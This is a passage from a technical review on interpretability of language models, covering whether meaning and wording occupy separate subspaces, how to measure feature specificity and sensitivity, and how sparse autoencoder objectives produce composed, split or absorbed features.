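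In larger models, Huang and Hahn used prompts that contradict facts the model learned in training. One prompt states that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then repeats the sentence up to "in". Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the prompt's answer about 60% of the time. The researchers then patched in vectors from prompts that replaced Planck's name with an invented one, for which the model had learned no facts. Patching a single 256-dimensional subspace made the model give the prompt's answer every time. The same subspace had no effect when the patch came from prompts that broke only the link to the earlier sentence. A 64-dimensional subspace showed the opposite pattern. The researchers urge caution because nobody has worked out the full circuits in these models.

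Some subspaces were less clear because the information in them varied with the text, for example when a certain pattern occurred, and the researchers could not interpret a few small ones. The method started with blocks of at least 32 dimensions, so it may have grouped together properties that need only a few directions. Like Guda's method, it produces orthogonal subspaces whatever the data.

The method's merging rule might also combine meaning and wording even if the model's heads read them separately, because a word's spelling carries a lot of information about its meaning. Failure to find separate subspaces this way would therefore be weak evidence against the hypothesis.

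### Reading the weights

Weights are the same for every input, so analyzing them doesn't require choosing prompts. A singular value decomposition of a head's QK matrix gives pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key, in order of their influence on attention. Several studies have treated these directions as features. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) investigates when this is justified.

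In one toy model, 20 features shared 10 dimensions, and a single attention head had to attend when the query contained one chosen feature and the key contained another. After training, the head's strongest pair of singular vectors pointed along those two features, which had also become orthogonal to the other 18. In a model with 100 features and 50 dimensions, 20 pairs aligned this way, the most important ones first.

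Franco and colleagues prove that alignment is exact if a head uses a single pair and the features are spread evenly over the space. It is approximate if the features overlap only a little. The experiments mostly concern heads that use fewer features than they have dimensions. Nobody can observe the true features in GPT-2 and Pythia, so Franco and colleagues tested whether a few singular directions account for most of an attention score, as they should if alignment holds. They report that they do, but this is only indirect evidence of alignment.

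Singular vectors are always at right angles to one another, so we can't use them to tell whether features are at right angles. In the earlier example, meaning lies along (1, 0) and wording along (0.8, 0.6). If a head matches meaning with meaning and wording with wording equally strongly, the strongest singular vector of its QK matrix lies halfway between those two directions, about 18 degrees from each.

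Even when the subspaces for meaning and wording are perpendicular, a head's weights alone may not identify them. If a head copies a plane unchanged, its weights fit a description in which it copies meaning and wording equally as well as one in which it copies any other pair of perpendicular directions in the plane. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, reduce this ambiguity by tying every component of a weight matrix to a feature in the model's activations. They evaluated the components by giving a language model four texts that activate one component and a fifth that activates another, and asking it to pick the odd one out. For components from Gemma-2-2B, the language model was right 62% of the time, compared with 20%, which is chance, for an earlier method that doesn't tie components to activations.

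### What a narrow task reveals about a head

Researchers usually name attention heads after the task that revealed them. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining heads on broad text, and concludes that a head's behaviour there rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. Its examples come from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Researchers at Anthropic knew one early attention head as part of a mechanism that measures the width of a line of text. On broad data, it also attends between the pieces of long words and between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". These behaviours form separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs, so the head probably does three unrelated jobs. When the researchers tried every year in a fixed prompt, they found that the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit they had not seen in the examples.

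Another head was known for selecting the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It seems to copy whatever the model has marked as relevant, including the next speaker in a dialogue, so the original task had revealed only one case of a more general behaviour.

A third head connects places, people and teams. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, though one of the cities is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own. The vectors of a country and its cities have an average cosine similarity of 0.17 in the residual stream, but the average falls to −0.47 after the head applies its query and key matrices. So two heads can read the same directions and use them in opposite ways. The pattern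 was much less clear in natural text, and the researchers think they have found only part of what the head does.

The concept and token heads were also identified using narrow tests, mostly with repeated names and random tokens. Some induction heads in Haiku match words across languages, and another matches the sounds of "gleam" and "dream" to find the end of a line of verse. Examining the concept heads on more varied text would show whether they copy word meanings in general or only in lists like those in the tests.

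### Where does one subspace end?

Even when a method finds two subspaces with different effects, the boundary between them may be arbitrary. This seems to be the case for Guda's second slice and the strongest directions of the remainder, since scrambling either one changed the output after about six tokens. Scrambling a random 12-dimensional subspace, as a control, changed the output only after 22.9 tokens on average, so rotating just any subspace does not produce such an early change.

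Scrambling the leading slice also changed the kind of response most often, in 42.3% of outputs, compared with 8.8% for the second slice and 1.5% for the random subspace. For example, when Llama 8B had to continue a story about a spacecraft, it began by offering to help with the story. Guda warns that the random subspace is not an entirely clean control. Like the random subspaces in Xu and colleagues' experiment, it probably contains little of the variation between prompts.

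Another control tests whether the parts need to be built around the predicted token. Guda measured how tightly vectors cluster in each part and compared the result with a division based on variance alone. The simpler division reproduced 80% of the difference in clustering between parts for short questions, 71% for story openings and 46% for a mixture that included code, mathematics and several languages. Short questions alone would therefore have given little reason to build the parts around the predicted token.

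The label given to a subspace can also mislead. Guda describes the leading slice as tracking surface form in the short questions. But in the instruction-tuned models, rewording a question barely moved its vector in this slice (a standardised effect of at most 0.063), while the vectors for different questions were well separated (1.55 to 1.91). On this evidence, the slice tracks meaning more than wording.

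### Tests for a claim of separability

A convincing claim that a model keeps meaning and wording in separate subspaces should pass these tests:

- The data contain each meaning in several written forms and each form with several meanings, and the probes work on combinations absent from their training data.
- The researchers fix the two subspaces in advance and use the same pair for every word.
- After they delete the semantic subspace, a newly trained linear probe can't recover the meaning but recovers the wording as well as before. Deleting the textual subspace has the reverse effect.
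- Patching the meaning of "GOAT" into "boat" makes the model write "goat", and patching only the wording makes it write "BOAT".
- The patched vectors resemble those from ordinary text, and the effect doesn't depend on directions that later components ignore.
- Other subspaces with as many dimensions and as much variance don't have the same effects.
- The researchers can identify which heads or layers write to each subspace and which read from it, and the effects persist when later layers have a chance to repair them.
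- The results hold on broad text and in more than one model.
- Moving a few directions from one subspace to the other makes the separation worse. Otherwise, the boundary could just as well be somewhere else.

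## What makes a feature respond to one kind of information only?

A model could keep meaning and wording in completely separate subspaces and still have features that respond to both. Each component that reads the residual stream has its own weights, which determine the parts of the stream it responds to. Separate subspaces only make it possible for a component to respond to one kind of information and ignore the other.

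A feature's selectivity is the degree to which it responds to one kind of information only, and it has two parts. A feature is specific to a property if it is inactive whenever the property is absent, and sensitive to it if it is active whenever the property is present. A feature for boats that also fires on goats isn't specific, and one that fires on "boat" but not on "dinghy" isn't sensitive.

### Measuring specificity and sensitivity

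Statisticians measure a detector's specificity by how often it does not fire when the property is absent. Interpretability researchers often measure something else. For example, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) defines specificity as the probability that a concept is present when the feature fires, which statisticians call precision.

For rare properties, the two measures can differ widely. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small transformer. Only 0.13% of its training tokens were in Arabic script. If a feature fired on every Arabic token and was silent on 99% of the others, only 12% of the tokens that activated it would be Arabic.

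The Arabic feature found in a sparse autoencoder did much better. Of the tokens that activated it, 81% were in Arabic script. The figure was 25% when the feature was barely active and 98% when it was strongly active, so its precision depends on the activation threshold. It was less sensitive. In random examples, it missed the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", but a second Arabic feature fired in exactly those places.

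A computer can recognise Arabic script from its characters, but most concepts are harder to detect. Anthropic's researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how relevant a concept was to each of 160,000 short texts, then checked whether the feature they had associated with that concept fired. They tested features for neuroscience, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions in an earlier model, Claude 3 Sonnet. All three failed to fire on most of the relevant texts. For example, the neuroscience feature did not fire on a passage about how scar tissue stops nerve fibres from growing, which Claude had rated 10 out of 10. They also found a feature that tends to fire near the word "brain", often where the neuroscience feature doesn't. They suggest that several features may together represent a broad topic, though they present these results as preliminary.

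In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measure a feature's sensitivity without describing its concept. They show a language model 15 short texts that activate the feature, have it write ten similar ones, and count how many of the new texts also activate it. They examined 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, from an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of those 1,347 features, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

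The new texts seem to be a fair test. In a blind comparison, human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its original examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it.

Larger SAEs had less sensitive features. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. These averages cover only features that fire fairly often and still fire on shortened versions of their examples. That rule excluded 51% of the features in the smaller SAEs and 79% in the largest, so the averages may not apply to rare features or those that need a long context.

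High sensitivity on this test doesn't show whether a feature responds to meaning or wording. Tian and colleagues illustrate their method with a watermelon feature, and every text they show contains the word "watermelon". A feature for the token and a feature for the fruit could both get a perfect score. Distinguishing them requires texts that describe the fruit without naming it and texts that contain the word for some other reason.

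### What a later component can read

Let m be 1 if a word means "boat" and 0 otherwise, and let t be 1 if it is in capitals and 0 otherwise. Suppose attention heads have added both signals to the same vector in separable subspaces. A later component can then combine them in various ways. In the table, ReLU is the function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0:

| Word | m | t | Reads m | Reads m + t | Reads ReLU(m + t − 1) |
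|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "goat" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "GOAT" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "boat" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "BOAT" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A component that reads m is selective for meaning. One that reads m + t responds to either property, so an output of 1 could come from either. The component in the last column detects the conjunction, a boat in capitals. All three components read the same vectors, so the heads' addition doesn't determine which features will be selective.

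The conjunction detector shows why specificity and sensitivity need separate tests. It fires only on words that mean "boat", so it is perfectly specific to that meaning, and a researcher who looked only at the words that activate it might well label it a boat feature. But it does not fire on those words when they are in lowercase. Some interpretable features with low sensitivity could be conjunctions of this kind, although Tian and colleagues did not test this.

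Normalisation complicates the simplest case, because a wording signal weakens the meaning signal when the two are rescaled together. The component that reads m still does not respond to "goat", but it responds less strongly to "BOAT" than to "boat".

### The cost of overlapping directions

Meaning and wording don't have to be at right angles for a readout to be selective. Suppose that meaning points along (1, 0) and wording along (0.5, 0.866), which is 60 degrees away. The vector for a word is

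m × (1, 0) + t × (0.5, 0.866)

Taking the dot product with the meaning direction, (1, 0), gives m + 0.5t, so half of the wording signal leaks into the result. Taking it with (1, −0.577) instead gives

m × 1 + t × (0.5 − 0.577 × 0.866) = m

The corrected direction is at a right angle to the wording direction, so it removes the leak completely. Such a direction exists whenever the two original directions are linearly independent, meaning neither is a multiple of the other.

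The correction multiplies the effect of random noise in the vector on the result by about 1.15, which is the length of the new direction, √(1 + 0.577²). In general, this factor is 1 divided by the sine of the angle between the two directions. It is 1 at 90 degrees but 5.8 at 10 degrees, where a readout could be selective in principle but very unreliable.

A model might therefore do better to tolerate some leakage. Suppose half of all words are in capitals, and each number in the vector has independent noise with variance s². After we subtract the average leak, the uncorrected readout has an error variance of s² + 0.0625, while the corrected one has 1.33s². The correction helps only if s is below about 0.43, and above that the less selective readout measures meaning more accurately.

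A nonlinear step can also block the leak. Subtracting 0.5 from m + 0.5t and applying ReLU gives 0 for "goat" and "GOAT", 0.5 for "boat" and 1 for "BOAT". The feature is active only for "boat" and "BOAT", so it would appear perfectly selective in a test that records only whether it fires. But capitals double its activation, which may affect the components that read it.

With many features in superposition, a linear correction can't remove every leak. In a plane, for example, no direction is at right angles to two features that point in different directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a nonlinear solution that small networks learned. When a feature excites an unrelated output, another neuron inhibits that output. If the inhibition is stronger than the excitation, a final ReLU sets the negative result to zero.

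### Pure and mixed selectivity

Neuroscientists make similar distinctions about cells. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, describe neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, that are tuned to mixtures of several aspects of a task. There are three possibilities for how a neuron responds to two properties:

- Pure selectivity: it responds to only one of them, as in the column for m.
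- Linear mixed selectivity: it adds up its responses to each, as in the column for m + t.
- Nonlinear mixed selectivity: its response to the combination differs from that sum, as in the conjunction column.

*Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category in the human brain* gives the example of a cell that responds to the combination of "female", "actress" and "blonde-haired" but to none of these properties alone.

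Detecting a conjunction requires a nonlinearity. Any linear readout, with or without a constant, has the form am + bt + c, so its responses to "goat" and "BOAT" add up to a + b + 2c, as do its responses to "GOAT" and "boat". For a conjunction detector, the first pair adds up to 1 and the second to 0, so no choice of a, b and c will work. Similarly, if a real feature's average responses to the two pairs have different totals, the feature mixes meaning and case nonlinearly.

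An MLP neuron can detect the conjunction of m and t by adding them, subtracting 1 and applying a function such as ReLU. An attention head can do it through its query-key product, since an attention score can contain m × t, which is 1 only when both are 1. However, m then describes the word the head attends from and t the word it attends to, so they describe the same word only when the head attends from a word to itself. The product also affects only how much the head copies from each position, so the conjunction only changes how strongly the head writes whatever it writes to the residual stream.

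Once a conjunction is available, later components can compute things linearly that they otherwise couldn't. For example, if a component needs to respond when a word either means "boat" or is in capitals, but not both, it can calculate

m + t − 2 × ReLU(m + t − 1)

This gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four words, values that no linear combination of m and t can produce. An MLP layer that computes "boat in capitals" for each word also preserves the pairing that a head would otherwise lose when it averages several words.

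Using one neuron to detect each pair of properties would take 499,500 neurons for 1,000 properties. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) constructs a much smaller network for inputs in which few properties are present at once. Each neuron checks whether at least two properties in a random subset are present. Averaging the outputs of the neurons whose subsets contain both properties in a pair shows whether that pair is present. Ignoring slowly growing factors, the number of neurons needed grows only as the two-thirds power of the number of properties. A linear readout of many neurons is selective for a conjunction, although no single neuron is. The result describes what happens as the number of properties becomes very large, so it doesn't establish that language models use this scheme.

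Findings on how common nonlinear mixing is in the brain vary with the area studied and the method used. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, report that sensory, decision-making and motor areas almost always mix features nonlinearly to some degree. They argue that this may help the brain transmit information reliably despite noisy neurons. But *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* found only limited nonlinear selectivity in the two areas it compared. Neither result shows how often nonlinear mixing occurs in transformers, but they suggest that mixing information may be useful, so a lack of selectivity is not necessarily a defect.

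### Discussing a topic and quoting its name

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. *Kolmogorov Complexity and Information Content* (2017) illustrates the difference with the sentence "Steve has five letters." The sentence mentions the name if it is about spelling, but uses the name to refer to a man if it means that Steve has received five letters in the post.

Suppose a feature fires on discussions of boats and also on the sentence "The password is 'boat'." Whether this is a failure of selectivity depends on what the feature is supposed to represent. The model may well represent the meaning of "boat" even when the text only quotes the word. A feature for the meaning of the current word should therefore fire in both cases, while a feature for the topic of the text should fire only on the discussions.

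*Speaking of Language* (2026) lists the question of whether one can trace the distinction between use and mention to a model's internal representations among its directions for research. The readout example suggests how to investigate it. If the feature is supposed to represent the topic, there are at least three explanations for why it fires on the quoted name:

- Shared direction: the directions for topic and name are different but overlap, and the feature's readout doesn't correct for the leak.
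- Merged upstream: an earlier component has written both signals along the same direction, so the feature receives only their sum.
- Correlated data: texts about boats usually contain the word "boat", so the feature learned to detect the name, and researchers mistook it for a topic feature.

Three kinds of text would help to tell these explanations apart. One discusses boats without the name ("The vessel left the harbour under sail"), one only quotes the name (the password), and one does both ("The boat left the harbour under sail"). If each signal has strength 1 and the effects simply add up, the predicted responses are as follows:

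| Explanation | Topic only | Name only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective topic feature | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared direction, 60° apart | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Merged upstream | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Name detector from correlated data | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Texts that discuss boats without using the word "boat" are the most informative about correlated data, because only the name detector does not activate on them. A researcher should use many such texts with different synonyms, in case the feature responds to a list of words such as "vessel" and "ship".

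Real features respond noisily, and thresholds can hide weak responses to the other kind of information, so response strength alone may not show whether the directions for topic and name overlap or an earlier component has merged them. A better test is to train a new linear readout on texts in which topic and name vary independently. If the readout can separate the two at the layer where the feature reads, their directions merely overlap. If it can separate them only in earlier layers, something in between has merged them. Patching the outputs of the intervening heads and MLPs with their outputs from texts without the name could then identify the component responsible.

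### Features that respond to "wait"

The closest measurements concern reasoning. Language models often use words such as "wait" when they reconsider a step in their written reasoning. A feature that is much more active on written reasoning than on other text could represent the reasoning or just those words.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing the words and the reasoning separately. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they chose the 100 features that best distinguished written-out reasoning from ordinary text. They then inserted a few of the words or phrases that most strongly activated each feature into text without reasoning. Depending on the combination, 45 to 90% of the features became more active. This range includes changes as small as 0.2 standard deviations, so not all of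 these features merely detect words. In the main experiments, 23 to 66% of the features showed a large effect (at least 0.8 standard deviations).

Ma and colleagues examined 248 of the features that passed this test. They had a language model look for non-reasoning text that would activate each feature, and for paraphrases of reasoning that would not activate it. None of the 248 met their definition of a genuine reasoning feature, and many responded to stock phrases such as "Let's break down". The standard was demanding because the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and a feature that is right most of the time could still fail. The results therefore show that these features are imperfect detectors of reasoning, but not how often they are wrong in ordinary use.

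Ma and colleagues also offer an explanation of how correlated data could produce such features. Suppose a vector for reasoning has a fixed component of 1 for the word "wait", while the rest of the signal varies with the text and is spread over 100 directions, with a strength of 0.1 in each. Both parts have length 1. But if an SAE's sparsity penalty subtracts 0.2 from every strength and sets negative results to zero, only the "wait" part survives, with a strength of 0.8. They prove a more general version for an idealised SAE. Real SAEs need not work exactly like this, and the reasoning signal may be less spread out than assumed here.

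Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, measured both kinds of error for five relations, including planning, cause and effect, and backtracking (revising a choice after meeting an obstacle). "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" expresses backtracking without the usual cue, "wait", while "Please wait by the entrance" contains the cue without backtracking. For each relation, they selected one feature of Qwen3.5-9B-Base from each SAE, fixed its activation threshold, then tested it on new passages of both kinds.

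The backtracking features from two ordinary SAEs, which process one token at a time, detected less than 5% of the passages without cues, but a feature from an SAE that processes the average vector of a whole passage detected 66%. The model's vectors therefore contain information about backtracking that remains when the wording changes.

Wang and colleagues combine the two kinds of error into one score by averaging the share of cue-free passages that a feature detects and the share of cue-only passages that it ignores. Any feature that fires equally often on both kinds of passage gets 50%, including one that never fires. Across the five relations, the two ordinary SAEs scored 46.6% and 25.9%. The second score means that the SAE's features fired more often on the cues without the reasoning than on the reasoning without the cues. Yet this SAE was the best at detecting reasoning in the original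 passages, where cues and reasoning often occur together. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ordinary SAEs, because the researchers deliberately put words that had activated their features into the cue-only passages. Three versions of an SAE that was trained on passage averages and also had to predict a neighbouring passage scored between 59.2% and 64.0%, still far from the 100% that a fully selective set of features would get.

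## Do sparse autoencoders reveal selective features or create them?

The features that fired on "wait" came from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), as do many of the features that researchers test for selectivity. If an SAE has a feature for "boat in capitals", the model may store that combination, or it may store meaning and letter case separately and the SAE has joined them. SAE training often rewards such joining.

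### The training objective

An SAE turns a vector x from the model into a long list of activations, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from that list. Bricken and colleagues use roughly this form:

f = ReLU(W (x − b) + c)

rebuilt x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts the matrix W, the constants b and c, and the directions d to minimise the average of

|x − rebuilt x|² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

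The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which pushes activations towards zero, and λ sets its weight. Doubling a direction's length and halving its activation would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so researchers usually fix every direction's length at 1. Some newer designs, called TopK SAEs, drop the penalty and keep only a set number of the largest activations.

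*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that only the reconstruction term is directly tied to the model. The preference for sparse activations is the researchers' assumption.

A two-number example shows how this assumption favours combinations. Suppose a vector's first number is 1 for a boat and −1 for a goat, and its second is 1 for capitals and −1 for lowercase, so "BOAT" is (1, 1). An SAE with separate features for boats and capitals needs two activations of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. An SAE with a single feature along (1, 1)/√2 needs one activation of √2, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Both reconstruct the vector perfectly, but the composed feature's penalty is 29% lower.

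### "The" in different kinds of text

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of various sizes on the MLP activations of a one-layer transformer. One of the larger SAEs had over a hundred features that responded mainly to "the", each in a different context, such as mathematics. They call these token-in-context features. Smaller SAEs often had one feature for the token or one for the context instead.

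They had not expected this, because storing "the" and "physics" separately would seem more natural than storing every pair. They consider two explanations. The model may store the parts separately while the L1 penalty pushes the SAE to learn pairs, or the model itself may store pairs. They think the second explanation is true to some extent, because pairs allow sharper predictions.

Contracts illustrate their argument. A contract often refers to one party as "the Company", so being in a contract makes "Company" much more likely after "the" but not after "a". If the model had separate features for the word and the type of text, and their effects on the next-token scores added up, a contract would have to raise the score of "Company" equally after both words. A feature for "the" in contracts can raise it after "the" alone.

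This argument is strongest for a one-layer model, where the MLP's output goes almost straight to the prediction. In a deeper model, earlier layers can keep the parts separate and a later MLP can combine them. The SAEs also decomposed the activations inside the MLP, after its nonlinear step, where we would expect to find conjunctions. So the many features for "the" are compatible with separate subspaces in the residual stream.

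Some of the finer features do reflect distinctions that the model uses. An SAE with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. With 4,096 features, it had three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for strings that encode readable text. The digit feature raised the scores of further digits much less than the letter feature did, which is correct because the tokeniser would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token.

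### Counting the active features

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a model that represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four features will still learn one for each combination of colour and shape, because then each object activates one feature instead of two.

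Sparsity doesn't always favour combinations, as one of the authors explained in the discussion. Take two independent subspaces with nine features each. An SAE can learn the 18 separate features or all 9 × 9 = 81 pairs. The number of active entries depends on how many features are active in each subspace at once:

| Active in each subspace | 81 composed features | 18 separate features |
|---|---|---|
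| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 |

With three active in each, an SAE that minimises the number of active entries should learn the separate features.

The L1 penalty complicates this because it depends on the size of the activations, not their number. Suppose all 18 features have strength 1 and are at right angles to each other. The nine active pairs can then rebuild the vector with activations of 0.47 each. These total 4.24, compared with 6 for the six separate features, so the pairs still have the lower penalty. But 0.47 is the correct value only if exactly three features are active in each subspace. If only two are active in the second subspace, the same activations rebuild the features in the first at two-thirds of their strength. When the number of active features varies, separate features therefore give a lower reconstruction error, even though pairs have a lower L1 penalty.

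Each position has exactly one token but may have several semantic features, so composition always needs one fewer entry than separation, however many semantic features are active. With three active, for example, composition needs three entries and separation needs four.

The size of the dictionary limits how many token-context pairs can have their own features. With 50,000 tokens and 1,000 contexts, there are 50 million pairs but only 51,000 parts. An SAE can include only the pairs that reduce its training loss the most, which may be why Bricken and colleagues found so many pair features for very common tokens such as "the", "a", "of" and full stops.

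### Can one layer show which features the model uses?

The Apollo post argues that even if we knew which set of features was sparsest, we wouldn't know which set the model uses. Later layers might use the 81 pairs even if the 18 parts give a sparser description, or the reverse. The activations at one layer don't settle this, because the answer depends on what later layers do with them.

In another example from the post, an MLP with ten neurons approximates x². The rest of the network uses only one direction in the ten-dimensional space of their activations. Nothing in the activations distinguishes this direction from others, so an SAE will probably miss it and find different ones.

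One reader pointed out that a researcher could see from the activations alone that a space splits into colour and shape. The reply was that this structure may exist without the model using it. Another reader argued that an SAE is still useful if it finds the right features but divides them up differently from the model, since later computations can show how the model divides them. An author answered that the same defence would apply to individual neurons, which also contain all the information. The reader replied that neurons are much harder to interpret, and that whether the model computes with "red square" or with "red" and "square" is moot. On this view, we can work out the effect of "red" from the effects of "red square" and "red circle", and it is useful just to know that the model represents red things and squares.

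The second objection is somewhat persuasive if the aim is a readable description of the model, but less so if the aim is to measure selectivity. An SAE might have features for "red square" and "red circle" but no single feature that fires on all and only red things. A researcher who judged the model by this SAE would conclude that the model has no selective feature for red, even if a later layer reads red perfectly.

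The authors accept that their argument is not conclusive, which is why the title includes "may be". They recommend using information from several layers, from gradients or from the weights, though this doesn't guarantee success. A reader pointed out, and the authors agreed, that crosscoders (SAE variants trained on several layers at once) could find the same combinations if every layer contains them.

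Interventions offer a more direct test. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) proposes keeping or removing subsets of SAE features while holding the rest of the activation fixed, then checking whether their joint effect equals the sum of their separate effects. For "the" in contracts, this would mean removing the features for the word, those for the context, and then both. If the effects add up, later layers probably use word and context separately. Otherwise, they may combine them, although normalisation can also make effects non-additive.

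One experiment comes close to testing wording against meaning in this way. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) added a second network to an SAE for OpenLLaMA-3B. The second network predicted the SAE's errors from its features and removed about 23% of the error. Linear combinations of features made up 95.5% of that correction and products of features only 4.5%, but the remaining error could still involve conjunctions. Claflin then altered one feature of the second network and measured the effect on words that were formal or casual and emotional or neutral. The effects of formality and emotion were not additive (p = 0.027). This is modest evidence, since it concerns one feature that Claflin picked from 7,500 because its activity varied most across the four kinds of text.

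### Composed features in a toy model

When researchers choose the features themselves, they can check whether an SAE finds them. Evan Anders and three co-authors did this in 2024, in work that *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) cites. Each input had four numbers, with exactly one of the first two and one of the last two active. A small network compressed these inputs into two dimensions, with the first pair at opposite ends of one axis and the second pair at opposite ends of a perpendicular axis. They then trained SAEs on the two-dimensional vectors.

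In their first dataset, the two active numbers were always equal. The SAEs mostly learned the diagonals, which represent combinations. Only one of the five SAEs they show for this dataset found even one of the original features.

A commenter pointed out that every vector in this dataset lies on one of the two diagonal lines, because the two active numbers are always equal. A method that finds those lines has therefore found the real structure of the data. Anders agreed that the SAEs had not really learned composed features in this case, and wished the post had started with the second dataset.

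In that dataset, the two active numbers vary independently, so the vectors fill a square. The SAEs learned the diagonals even more consistently. If all the features have the same length and reconstruction is perfect, the average penalty is 1λ for the original axes and 0.94λ for the diagonals, so a 6% lower penalty seems to have been enough for the SAEs to learn the diagonals.

Another commenter argued that an SAE can't be expected to recover the original axes, because its training data contain no information about them. The second dataset does contain such information, because positions along the two original axes are independent, while positions along the two diagonals are not (a vector at the far end of one diagonal must be near the middle of the other). A method that looked for independence could therefore find the original axes, but the L1 penalty doesn't reward independence.

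In a third dataset, 75% of the examples had only one active number. SAEs found the original features more often, but not reliably. By the same calculation, the penalty is 0.63λ for the original axes and 0.77λ for the diagonals, so the objective favours the original axes. The remaining failures must come mostly from training getting stuck in local minima, which may be less of a problem in larger models. Adding a penalty for similar directions didn't help.

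### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting is the tendency of larger SAEs to replace one feature with several narrower ones, as happened with base64. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that an SAE for Gemma-2-2B had one feature that fired on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another that fired on tokens starting with a capital "L". Both are easy to interpret, so this kind of splitting does little harm, but neither feature responds to both cases of the letter.

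Absorption, which occurs when one feature implies another, is worse because it is harder to notice. The token "short" always starts with "S", so an ideal SAE would activate one feature for "short" and another for "starts with S". Training can lower the sparsity penalty by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature and switching the general feature off for that token. As with "BOAT", one activation of 1.41 then replaces two of 1.

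Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. But when the second feature occurred only with the first, the SAE's feature for the first stopped firing whenever the second was present.

They found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B. One SAE feature seemed to detect tokens that start with "S", but it did not activate on "short", where a feature for that token activated instead. The token feature's direction was only slightly aligned with a linear probe for the first letter (a cosine of 0.12, about a fifth of the general feature's), but its activation was about five times as strong. Removing the token feature made the model much worse at naming the first letter of "short". After they deleted the probe's direction from the feature, removing it no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore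 using first-letter information that the SAE had stored in a feature for a particular word.

Chanin and colleagues note that the feature for "short" probably also carries some of the word's meaning. If so, a single SAE feature combines meaning, a particular token and a fact about its spelling. They cite earlier work that split such mixtures by training a second SAE on the first one's feature directions. The second SAE broke a feature for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". The first two are semantic and the last is textual, so the original feature was selective for a word but mixed two kinds of information. The model may still represent these parts in separate subspaces.

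Absorption appeared in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds trained by others, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. Their measure counts only cases where the general feature does not activate at all and a single other feature clearly replaces it, so it probably underestimates absorption. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35 in a broader comparison.

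That survey cautions that researchers measure these absorption rates against probes trained on labelled examples, not against features the model is known to use. Models can themselves merge features that tend to occur together. An SAE that copies such a merger would look faulty by this measure even though it describes the model correctly. The experiment on "short" is less open to this doubt because it tested the effect on the model's answers.

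Researchers are still looking for a remedy. *Tree SAE* (2026) tries to learn the hierarchy of features explicitly. In its example of absorption, a feature for female names comes to mean "female name except Lily". *C²R* (2026) attributes the problem to the usual penalty, which considers one example at a time, and adds a penalty that compares activations across examples. Its theoretical guarantee would rule out splitting and absorption, two ways in which SAEs distort selectivity, but would not show that the model uses the resulting features.

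### Features with several dimensions

SAEs also split features for a geometric reason. Two SAE directions can span the plane of a circle, such as GPT-2's circle for the days of the week, but then both must usually be active. Engels and colleagues explain that the sparsity penalty discourages this, so an SAE is likely to learn many directions, each covering a small part of the circle.

They count a feature with several dimensions as a single feature only if it is irreducible. A feature is reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can divide it into two parts that are either statistically independent, like latitude and longitude, or never active together, like breeds of dog. By this definition, a plane with meaning along one axis and an independent letter case along the other would hold two features. The circle of weekdays holds one, because knowing a day's position along one axis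 limits its possible positions along the other.

The researchers looked for such features by grouping SAE directions that pointed in similar ways and examining the vectors reconstructed from each group. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the circles for weekdays, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined score for irreducibility. The researchers don't know why they found so few other interpretable examples. Their definition is statistical, so meeting it doesn't show that the model treats a feature as a unit. They needed separate interventions to show this for the calendar circles.

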